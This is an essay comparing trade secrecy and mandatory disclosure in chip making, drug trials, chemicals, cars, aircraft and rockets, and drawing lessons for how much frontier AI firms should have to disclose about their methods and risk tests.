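Very little of a chip's manufacturing process is visible in the finished product. Specialist companies buy new chips, slice them open and photograph them with electron microscopes. They can measure the transistors and identify the materials, but they can't determine the furnace temperatures, the temporary layers that the manufacturer washed away or the number of chips that failed. But competitors can photograph and copy a chip's layout, so in 1984 the US Congress created a special right over layouts, known in law as mask works.

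TSMC protects its process mainly by controlling what people can access and disclose. It restricts phones with cameras in its factories, limits which files each employee can open and takes suspected leakers to court. It sued the Chinese chip maker SMIC twice over trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million in 2009. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people who had worked for TSMC with stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process, then its newest.

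Yet TSMC is also one of the largest recipients of US patents, and its engineers present new processes at scientific conferences. At one in December 2024, they reported the 2-nanometre process's improvements in speed, power use and density. TSMC disclosed roughly what the technology could do but kept the manufacturing details private, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4's technical details.

A leaked secret can be worth more to a competitor in AI than in chip making. A competitor that obtained TSMC's manufacturing settings would still need the same machines, which cost billions of dollars, and people who know how to run them. An AI firm can sometimes explain a valuable training method in a few pages, and a rival that already has enough computing power can try it in its next model. AI firms therefore have an even stronger commercial reason for secrecy than chip makers, but other researchers could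 also gain more from publication.

### Survey evidence

Surveys suggest that SpaceX and TSMC's preference for secrecy is common. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, sent a questionnaire in 1994 to 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States and received 1,478 replies. They analysed 1,165 of the replies, leaving out the smallest firms and business units. Laboratory managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. The methods included patents, secrecy, lead time (being first to market) and strengths in manufacturing or sales that a copier would lack.

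Secrecy and lead time were the most effective ways to protect new products, each working for just over 50% of innovations on average. Patents were the least effective of the major methods, and worked for more than 50% of product innovations only in drugs and medical equipment. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective method. Managers in the semiconductor industry relied on secrecy and lead time to protect products, and mainly on secrecy to protect processes. As in the hinge example, the reason Cohen and colleagues give is that outsiders rarely see a process, so its owner can hide it more easily and is less likely to notice an infringement.

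They also asked why firms had decided against patenting their most recent unpatented invention. The most common reason was that competitors could legally design around the patent, but many managers also worried about how much the application would reveal. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Firms that did patent often had other motives. Makers of complex products such as semiconductors commonly used patents to force rivals into negotiations over each other's technology.

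Secrecy seems to have become more important between 1983 and 1994. In a 1983 survey, it was not among the top two ways of protecting new products in any of the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare with their own similar survey. By 1994 it was among the top two in 24 of them. The surveys used different scales, so the researchers compared rankings, and they limited their own sample to large firms. They could not explain the change.

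The scores count innovations without weighing their value, so a firm that protects a tenth of its innovations with patents gets a low patent score even if that tenth brings in most of its profit.

The US government now simply asks companies how important each type of legal protection is to them. In 2022, 45.5% of companies that did or paid for research rated trade secrets very important, and 28.1% rated utility patents, the ordinary kind for inventions, very important, according to NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*. An earlier NCSES report put the 2018 figures at 51.7% for trade secrets and 31.3% for utility patents. The table shows the percentage of companies in selected industries that rated each type very important in 2022.

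| Industry | Trade secrets | Utility patents |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 57.9 | 44.7 |
| Guided missiles, space vehicles and parts | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 48.9 | 31.1 |
| Software publishers | 45.0 | 16.2 |

Of these industries, software publishing is the closest to AI. Nearly three times as many software publishers rated trade secrets very important as rated patents very important. The space figures deserve little weight, because such round percentages suggest that only a handful of companies answered.

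These surveys cover manufacturers and other companies with very different products, so keeping methods secret seems to be ordinary business practice. But the surveys don't show that secrecy is good for society, since firms presumably rated how important it is to their own business.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

The best-known exception is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947. In April 1952 it invited about 40 companies to a seminar on how to make transistors, which lasted more than a week and included a visit to a working factory. Each company had paid $25,000 towards a patent licence. The guests included Texas Instruments, then a small company. Bell Labs printed the lectures in a thick manual that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The seminar taught companies how to get the process to work in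 practice, which patents usually leave out.

AT&T could share its transistor technology without threatening its income, which came from telephone service at prices that regulators set to give it a reasonable return. Better transistors from other companies would improve its own network. It also had a legal reason to share. In 1949 the US government had sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric, partly because AT&T allegedly refused to license patents to competitors. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues conclude in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that the lawsuit made transistor technology spread faster.

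The two sides settled on 24 January 1956, without testimony or any finding that AT&T had broken the law, according to a later opinion in the case, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1981). AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and later patents for a reasonable fee. The free patents made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and more than half of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

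To find out whether the free licences led to more innovation, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year of publication, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups gained citations at almost the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, after AT&T had offered the government compulsory licensing to settle the lawsuit. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

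Over the first five years, citations of the Bell patents by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing with helping the American chip industry get started.

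All of the increase came from outside the telephone equipment industry, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in the journal version of the study. They attribute this to AT&T's local telephone companies, which kept buying from Western Electric and so left competitors with almost nobody to sell to, even with free access to the patents.

This limits what we can learn about AI from the AT&T case. The licences helped companies in markets where AT&T didn't compete, so it lost few sales. Frontier AI firms would have to share with direct competitors, which is where the incentive argument predicts the most harm. AT&T's regulated profits also gave it unusual protection against any loss. Even so, its own inventors built on its patents somewhat less after the decree.

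### Permission to use and access to knowledge

The 1956 decree differs in a more basic way from a rule that would make AI firms publish their methods, because it covered inventions that AT&T had already disclosed in Bell's patents in return for exclusive rights. The decree gave people permission to use what they could already read. A rule that forced a company to publish a trade secret would give people knowledge they didn't have, even though the company had never agreed to disclose it in return for exclusive rights.

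Licensing is also easier to control and reverse than publication. A government can attach conditions to a licence, set a fee or limit who receives one, and if the policy fails, it can return to the old rules for future inventions. It can't withdraw a published training method that competitors have already read, and foreign governments and criminals can read that method as easily as start-ups can.

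Governments have sometimes required companies to share technical information as well as license their patents. According to the Justice Department, an antitrust decree against IBM made the company give technical information to firms that licensed its patents on tabulating machines, which processed punched cards. But this duty lasted five years, covered specified products and applied to manufacturing in the United States. The decree is a precedent for making a dominant company share know-how with particular firms, but a weak one for making every AI developer publish its methods.

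The comparison with rocket and chip makers therefore gives AI firms good support for keeping their training methods secret. So far, it does not support withholding information about hazards, because a welding technique or furnace setting is not evidence that somebody may get hurt, and the surveys asked only how companies protect inventions. Rocket operators are secretive about their engines but must report accidents to the government. Pharmaceutical companies were more likely than chip makers or software publishers to call trade secrets very important, but they must show regulators what happened to the patients in their trials.

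## What happened when drug companies were made to publish their trials?

The drug industry is the best-measured example of what happens when the law makes companies publish their research. Drug companies have long had to show regulators their trial results before selling a new medicine. But until this century they could largely choose which results doctors and patients saw, much as AI firms now choose which test results to release. The United States and Europe have since taken away much of that choice, and researchers have compared what companies published before and after the change.

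### Publishing only the good trials

A clinical trial compares volunteers who receive a treatment with another group, which often receives a placebo (a dummy pill). Companies usually run several trials of a drug, and the results vary by chance even if the trials are identical. Suppose a drug improves patients' scores on a depression scale by two points on average, and six equally large trials find improvements of 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 and −1 points. If the company publishes only the first three, every number it publishes is accurate, but their average is four points, so the drug looks twice as good as it is.

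Doctors who read medical journals can't correct for this, since they don't know about the missing trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does know about them, because a company that wants its approval to sell a drug must report all its phase II and phase III trials, which test whether the drug works in patients. FDA reviewers then write their own assessments, which the agency releases for the drugs it approves.

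Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, used these assessments to find out what was missing from the journals. In a 2008 paper, he and his colleagues examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, including Prozac and Zoloft, with more than 12,000 patients in total. For each trial, they noted whether the FDA thought the drug had clearly beaten the placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure the trial was designed to test. Then they looked for a journal article on the same trial and compared its results with the FDA's.

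The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies left 22 of these unpublished and published another 11 as if they were positive, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of similar cases across medicine. A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs did work better than a placebo on average, but their advantage looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

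*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that companies could make a negative trial look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or presenting a secondary measure as the main one. They could also hide a trial in an article that combined several. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that only nine had never been published, while 23 appeared only in combined articles. Just 5% of the combined articles reached a negative conclusion. A company could then truthfully say it had published a trial, even though hardly anyone could find the result.

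### Paxil

Turner's study was about exaggerated benefits, but companies could hide evidence of harm in the same way. The FDA had approved GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) only for adults, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other patients, and many gave Paxil to children and teenagers.

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. The state alleged that the company had run at least five trials of Paxil in young people and published only one. Together, the trials gave little evidence that the drug helped this age group and suggested that it increased suicidal thoughts. The state also cited a 1998 internal document that recommended managing the release of the results to limit commercial damage.

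The company denied wrongdoing and settled that August for $2.5 million (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*), a tiny amount for a business with annual sales of about £20 billion. More importantly, the settlement required GlaxoSmithKline to post summaries of its trial results online. The FDA later ordered paroxetine and other antidepressants to carry its strongest type of warning, about suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents.

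New York brought this case under ordinary fraud law, so it didn't need a special law on publishing trials. Fraud law can also apply to other companies that mislead customers about a danger. But a fraud case can begin only once somebody outside the company suspects the evidence exists. In this case, many children had already taken the drug by then.

### The duty, step by step

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine. At first it listed trials, mainly of treatments for serious diseases, but not their results. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse articles about trials whose sponsors had not registered them before enrolling participants. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then required sponsors to register many more trials and to post their results. The act was so unclear about which trials it covered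 that the government issued a detailed rule, which took effect in 2017.

The survey of American universities *Clinical trial registration and reporting* and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) describe how the system now works.

1. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or other body in charge of a trial, checks whether the law covers it. Most trials of drugs, vaccines and medical devices count if the FDA regulates the product and the trial has a link to the United States. Phase I drug trials, which are small early studies mainly of safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt.
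2. Within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, the sponsor registers the trial. It has to name the primary and secondary outcomes and say how and when it will measure them.
3. Within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, the sponsor posts tables of results. These cover the outcomes it named, the number of deaths, all serious adverse events and the more common minor ones. It can ask for a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product.
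4. If the results don't appear, the FDA can send a preliminary notice, and 30 days later a public notice of noncompliance. After another 30 days it can seek a fine.

Registration makes the later steps much harder to avoid. If a registered trial never reports its results, anybody can see that they are missing. If the sponsor changes the primary outcome, readers can find the change by comparing the article with the original entry.

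The 2017 rule also extended the duty to post results to products that the FDA had never approved. When a company abandons an unapproved drug because it harmed volunteers, other companies still need to know, since they may be about to test a similar drug on people.

The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $3.65 million. That could ruin a small research group, but it is little compared with the sales of a successful drug. The FDA can also seek a court order or criminal prosecution.

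The European Union requires sponsors to post results for all drug trials conducted there since 2004, normally within 12 months of the trial's end. The American requirement is narrower and, by one 2021 estimate, covers just under a quarter of all trials.

### What companies still keep secret

These ClinicalTrials.gov tables can show a competitor how many patients had a heart attack, but not how to make the drug. A company gives the FDA a detailed account of its manufacturing process, but US law forbids the agency to release trade secrets. This secrecy matters most for medicines made in living cells, because the choice of cells and their growing conditions affect the final product. Drug companies still rated trade secrets highly in the 2022 government survey, fifteen years after the disclosure law passed.

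The FDA has also shown that it can publish the reasons for its decisions while protecting companies' secrets. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters explaining why it had not approved particular drugs, often with redactions to protect intellectual property, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. Ritu Baral, a biotechnology analyst, told BioSpace that the letters made it hard for companies to misrepresent why a drug was rejected. Google has proposed audits of AI firms, and a regulator could publish the results with similar redactions.

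### Did the published record become more honest?

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table compares these drugs with the earlier ones. "Effect size" is a drug's average advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine trials that used different scales.

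| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Companies had become more open about failure, but they still accurately published fewer than half of the negative trials, compared with all 15 positive ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' effects halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. As a percentage it fell less, from about 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs also had smaller effects.

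The list of newer trials gives some reason to think registration helped. Journal articles accurately reported six of the eight negative trials that had a registry number, compared with one of the seven that didn't. But five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference may be due more to that drug's developers than to registration. Many of the trials also took place before the 2007 law, so the journals' 2005 rule is at least as likely to have caused any improvement.

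*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

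Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most favourable one as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure related to heart disease other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have chosen that measure as the primary outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, a similar share to the earlier ones.

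The before-and-after comparison can't prove this. Every trial after 2000 was registered, so there are no unregistered trials from the same years to compare them with. Ordinary heart care had also improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparison drugs probably don't explain the fall, but they say they can't establish a cause. The trials they studied were also publicly funded, and the fall began before the 2007 law. Their result is therefore evidence for making researchers name their main test in advance, but not much evidence for or against making companies post results.

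Posting results also doesn't guarantee a consistent account. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined phase III trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result differed between the journal and the database. Some of these differences may be trivial, but readers can find them only because they have both versions.

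### Late results and missing fines

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials in the database whose results were due under the 2017 rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and at any time for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. Many sponsors were only slightly late, as the median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

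Drug companies reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government, according to Fierce Biotech. Companies probably did better because large ones have departments that handle such duties, as George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, explained in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. Frontier AI firms could afford similar departments. But DeVito and colleagues found that drug companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave a trial unreported once it was overdue. Some of those companies may have dropped the product and lost interest, and others may have had something to hide.

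The 2017 rule seems to have helped. Before it, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that sponsors had reported results for only 13.4% of 13,327 trials within a year. The sample included some trials the law didn't cover, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the two figures suggest.

More recent figures are better, although the FDA and outside researchers disagree about them. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but that may be partly because older trials have had longer to report.

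The FDA has been slow to use its powers. In July 2026 its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. By one estimate, the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines under the law (*In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, The Good Men Project, 2026, first published in Undark). In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

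The FDA has also tried asking companies and researchers to comply voluntarily. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 of them about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects this to bring out hundreds of missing results because similar reminders worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the FDA should start imposing fines. Counting how many of those trials have their results reported over the next year would test Bruckner's prediction.

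Europe has a similar problem. A study by Bruckner, described in the Undark article, found that sponsors miss the deadline for about half of the trials in the EU's current database. *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has begun enforcement sooner than campaigners expected.

Sponsors may comply more often when a regulator has asked for a particular study. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes a study which found that companies had completed this work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covered and had published the vast majority of the results.

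### Did the duty reduce drug research?

According to the incentive argument, compulsory publication should lead companies to do less research. Trial results are evidence about a product, but they can also help competitors. If a company spends $100 million to learn that blocking a certain protein doesn't treat Alzheimer's disease, its rivals can read the result and avoid the same expense. A patent on the failed drug doesn't compensate the company, because nobody wants to copy the drug.

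The economist Joshua Krieger found in 2021 that drug companies became more than twice as likely to drop a project after a competitor failed with the same technology in the same market. Publishing failures can therefore redirect research. Much of that change is useful because fewer patients volunteer to test drugs that are unlikely to work, but a company may also give up on a drug that would have succeeded. Krieger studied news of failures in general, so his result doesn't show how much the 2007 law added to this effect or whether the law reduced total spending.

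Kaplan and Irvin mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. This is weak evidence that disclosure held back drug development, because the decline began nine years before the 2007 law required anyone to post results. A better test would compare investment in products the law covered with investment in similar products it left out.

### Why the duty was workable

A clinical trial is easier to regulate than AI testing because it has a beginning, a main question and an end. The law can set one deadline based on when the first participant enrols and another based on when the last measurement is taken. AI testing has no such clear units. A developer may run thousands of tests while it trains a model, change the wording of the questions, fix a fault and test again. If a law covered every run, firms would publish more figures than the public could make sense of,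 but if it covered only the "final" test, a firm could keep testing privately until it got a result it liked. A workable rule might require a firm to register its main risk tests before running them on the version it plans to release. Even with clinical trials, lawmakers needed ten years to settle which ones the law covered, and TranspariMED argues that the FDA still has to study individual files to tell whether a trial is covered.

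The FDA also holds the results of trials that never reach a journal. Turner could count the missing antidepressant trials only because companies had already given the agency their complete trial results to win approval. A frontier AI firm doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model in the United States, so no regulator has a comparable file. An outsider who reads a system card can't tell how many risk tests the firm ran.

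Medical journals gave drug companies another reason to register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Companies want their best results in respected journals because doctors read them before prescribing. Journals have less leverage over AI firms, which can reach their customers through a blog post.

Drug companies could also publish their trials at less commercial risk because their products had other protection. A patent usually covers the drug itself, and for several years US and European law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data to win approval. AI firms lack comparable protection for their training methods. That is a good reason not to make them publish those methods, but a much weaker reason to let them withhold risk tests.

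## What must makers of chemicals, cars, aircraft and rockets disclose about danger?

Drug companies learn about many of a medicine's dangers from trials they must run before selling it. Other manufacturers often learn of a danger unexpectedly, from a worker's blood test or a crash, so their legal duty to disclose begins with a discovery or an accident. Many faults in AI systems are also discovered unexpectedly.

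### Chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately" tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA guidance allows 30 calendar days to report. The only exception is when the company knows the agency already has the information.

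Individual employees may have this duty too, unless their employer has a proper internal procedure for such reports. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, an archived guidance page, the employer must tell employees who raise a danger whether it passed their report on to EPA. If it didn't, it must also tell them that the law protects their right to report to EPA themselves.

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act generally lets the EPA publish health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, even if the company objects. But the agency may not publish anything that reveals how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. If a study finds that a solvent damages rats' livers, the public can read it, but the manufacturing process stays secret. Congress adopted a similar rule for pesticides, which largely survived a challenge by Monsanto in the Supreme Court.

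The public has often learned less than section 14 allows. Companies have claimed that a chemical's name is confidential, so a reader might learn that a substance causes tumours without learning which one. In 2016 Congress made companies justify most secrecy claims and renew them every ten years. The EPA has also failed to publish reports it could have released. In 2021 The Intercept reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial risk since January 2019 and had published only one. The EPA resumed publication in 2022.

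Companies have also failed to report. In 1991 the EPA offered to limit fines for companies that searched their files for studies they should have sent in. More than 100 companies took part and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that barely breaks down in nature, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then tested women who worked at the plant. Two of seven babies born to workers had eye defects, but seven births are far too few to establish a cause, and later rat studies did not confirm 3M's result. DuPont also found that PFOA had crossed the placenta from a pregnant worker to her baby.

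In 1984 the company found PFOA in tap water near the plant. By 1991 it knew that the level in a local supply exceeded its own safety guideline for the community. The EPA learned of the 1981 blood results only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill. Bilott had obtained the company's documents through a lawsuit.

The EPA filed two complaints in 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005. According to EPA (2005), the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, the largest the agency had ever obtained in such a proceeding, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $16.5 million total equaled about five and a half hours of DuPont's sales that year. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that the settlement covered eight alleged violations and that DuPont did not admit liability.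 By the time of the settlement, researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of Americans tested.

DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). This defence points to a weakness in section 8(e), which relies on a company to decide whether its own evidence suggests a substantial risk, even though it has a financial reason to decide that it doesn't. In 1981 DuPont could argue that finding a chemical in a baby's blood didn't prove that it did any harm. That argument would have been a weaker excuse for not reporting if companies had been required to report any chemical they found in a newborn's blood.

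Stronger evidence of harm came from a separate lawsuit by local residents. Its settlement paid for a panel of independent scientists, who drew on health data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the spin-off that had taken over the plant, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims. An earlier report would have given residents and water companies a chance to find out decades sooner, although it might not have led to a ban, because the EPA's powers over existing chemicals were weak.

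### Cars

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes involving two kinds of system. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control the car's speed while a person watches the road. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently requires a company to report a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The report is due within five days of the company hearing about the crash, even if its only source is an unconfirmed news story. Companies with automated driving systems must also report many minor crashes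 once a month. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These triggers leave companies much less discretion than section 8(e) does. A carmaker must report a crash if an airbag inflated, whether or not it considers its software dangerous.

The order survived a proposal to repeal it. Advisers to President-elect Trump recommended repeal in late 2024, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which cited Reuters. Tesla disliked the order and thought the data could mislead consumers. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported, but it also had more cars with such systems on the road and collected more crash data than its competitors.

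NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report the worst crashes within a day, file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. That is roughly 175 hours for each of about 110 companies, or about a month of one employee's time. In May 2026 the agency said it would leave the order unchanged for now and planned to write it into permanent regulations.

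NHTSA publishes the reports as a table that it updates every month. Companies may request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The agency reasoned that police reports and other public records usually contain the rest.

The written account is often the most useful part. In October 2025 two Teslas stopped on highways, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been on but withheld all three items, according to *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026), which summarised reporting by the electric-car news site Electrek. The public therefore can't tell which system was on or why the cars stopped. The software may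 have braked for no reason, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with the redacted records in November.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing details. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the agency could withhold Tesla's software versions and written accounts, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). But the judge found that NHTSA hadn't justified withholding other manufacturers' information, and hadn't yet shown what harm would come from revealing whether each Tesla was in suitable conditions. The judge gave some weight to the fact that NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests for secrecy, because the company had come to rely on this. A regulator that readily agrees to keep information confidential can therefore make that information harder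 for the public to get later.

About two months after the ruling, Tesla released the accounts of all 17 crashes in its Austin robotaxi service up to March 2026. It had argued that publishing them would let competitors judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In two others, a remote operator took control and drove the car into a fence or a barricade. None of the accounts explained how Tesla's software worked, although competitors could learn from them what kinds of obstacles it missed. Tesla had mostly been hiding evidence that it was not to blame, along with a real weakness in its use of remote operators. It still withholds written accounts of its driver-assistance crashes.

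Even a complete count of crashes can mislead if readers don't know how far the cars drove. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo was also putting more cars on the road, so the increase doesn't show that its cars became more dangerous. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, because it uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, not to compare companies. The same problem would arise if AI firms had to report incidents but not how much people used their models.

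NHTSA also doesn't require anyone to verify the reports. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency $1.5 million, admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators could discover the omission because the crash was on video. If an AI firm left something out of a report on a private test, there might be no outside evidence of it.

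### Aircraft

An airline that has an accident in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and send a written report within ten days. It must also notify the board of some incidents that could have ended much worse, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines or fine them. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, then a final report on the probable cause and a public file of evidence.

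To get an aircraft approved, a manufacturer gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) detailed design data, which the agency keeps confidential. The manufacturer must also report certain serious defects to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. Manufacturers help the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with its investigations because they know their designs best, but the board writes the findings. US law lets the NTSB publish even a trade secret to protect health and safety, after the company has had a chance to comment.

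The Boeing 737 Max shows why this exception matters. Two crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. How MCAS worked was method information, but nobody could explain the danger without describing it. Indonesia's investigators published a detailed account of MCAS in their report on the first crash.

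Some of the most useful safety information is reported voluntarily. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report mistakes and near misses. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Airlines also share staff reports and flight data with the FAA under rules that protect this information from public release.

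This protection exists because people would stop reporting their own mistakes if they expected punishment or bad publicity. A near miss may leave no trace except in the pilot's memory, so a legal duty to report it would be hard to enforce. The argument for protection is weaker for flight data, which the aircraft records whether or not anyone wants to report a problem. AI firms' automatic logs are more like flight data, while an engineer's private worry about a model is more like a pilot's report.

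### Rockets

The FAA also licenses private rocket launches. After a mishap, the operator must notify the agency immediately if anyone has died or been seriously injured, and otherwise within 24 hours. The operator must also submit a preliminary written report within five days. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, nine kinds of event can trigger an investigation, including dangerous debris landing outside the planned area.

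The FAA may approve exceptions in advance for failures that a company expects during a test. For Starship's ninth flight, in 2025, the approved exceptions included engine failure during the landing burn, according to Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*.

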